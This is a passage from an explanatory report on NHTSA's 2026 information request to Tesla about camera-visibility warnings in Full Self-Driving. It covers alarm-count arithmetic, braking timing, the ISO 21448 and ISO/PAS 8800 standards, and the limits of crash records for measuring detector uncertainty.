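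In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks questions similar to those in the research on image warnings. It asks how the software identifies an obscured view, for example through confidence scores, and what confidence threshold triggers an alert. It requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct non-alarms for two versions of the warning software, and the number of training images with fog, glare or dust. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in each condition.

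All four counts are necessary. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of a fleet's 10,000 minutes of driving, and the software raises an alarm in 90 of those minutes and in 1% of the clear ones. That makes 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A driver who learns that most alarms are false may start to ignore them, and the company may raise the alarm threshold to prevent this, which causes more misses. NHTSA also asks whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility increased the number of missed hazards, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

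Several of the letter's questions are about timing, which the image benchmarks don't measure. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 112 metres to stop. An alert about a stationary vehicle must come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach it at that speed, so a monitor whose score passes the threshold one second before impact is of little use, even if its AUROC is 97%.

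In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions, including those about alert thresholds, false braking and the individual crashes. No recall appears to have followed so far.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning safety from hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still give the detector no useful image. The standard calls for developers to identify such triggering conditions, test the system under the known ones, and search for hazardous situations they have not thought of.

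ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which applies to machine learning in road vehicles, calls for developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and keep monitoring the system after release. Neither document sets a minimum AP under blur or a maximum calibration error, so developers have to choose and justify these limits themselves.

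Corruption benchmarks work well for testing known hazards. Once a developer has identified motion blur at dusk as a triggering condition, they can use simulated blur to find the strength at which the detector starts to miss pedestrians, provided they have linked the severity levels to real exposure times and speeds. Simulation is much less helpful for finding unknown hazards, because it produces only the corruptions that someone has programmed. Finding unknown hazards requires driving and records of what went wrong.

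### What crash records reveal about uncertainty

The nine crashes show that a camera-based system in ordinary use can lose sight of a vehicle and fail to warn the driver in time. They don't show how often this happens, partly because the crash count is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The number of miles driven in fog or glare is also missing. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility.

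Crash records are also a selected sample. They contain cases in which the software missed a hazard and the driver didn't step in, but leave out misses that a driver corrected, alarms that worked and false alarms. An AUROC can't be computed from crashes alone because it needs both positive and negative cases.

The conditions in NHTSA's letter also differ from those in this research. The letter is about glare, fog and airborne dust, and NHTSA defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle can't clear, noting that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. NHTSA doesn't list motion blur or sensor noise, although they may have contributed to some of the crashes.

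Public crash records don't show the detector's uncertainty. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions in the federal crash records limit what the public can learn. Even a complete crash report might not show it unless the car had stored its confidence scores. If FSD never detected a vehicle, the detector may have produced no box and therefore no σ, or a box with a score just below the threshold.

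NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash covers the 15 seconds before impact. Detection scores and image warnings from those 15 seconds would distinguish the two cases. The same data from uneventful drives in similar fog or glare would show whether the scores were unusual.
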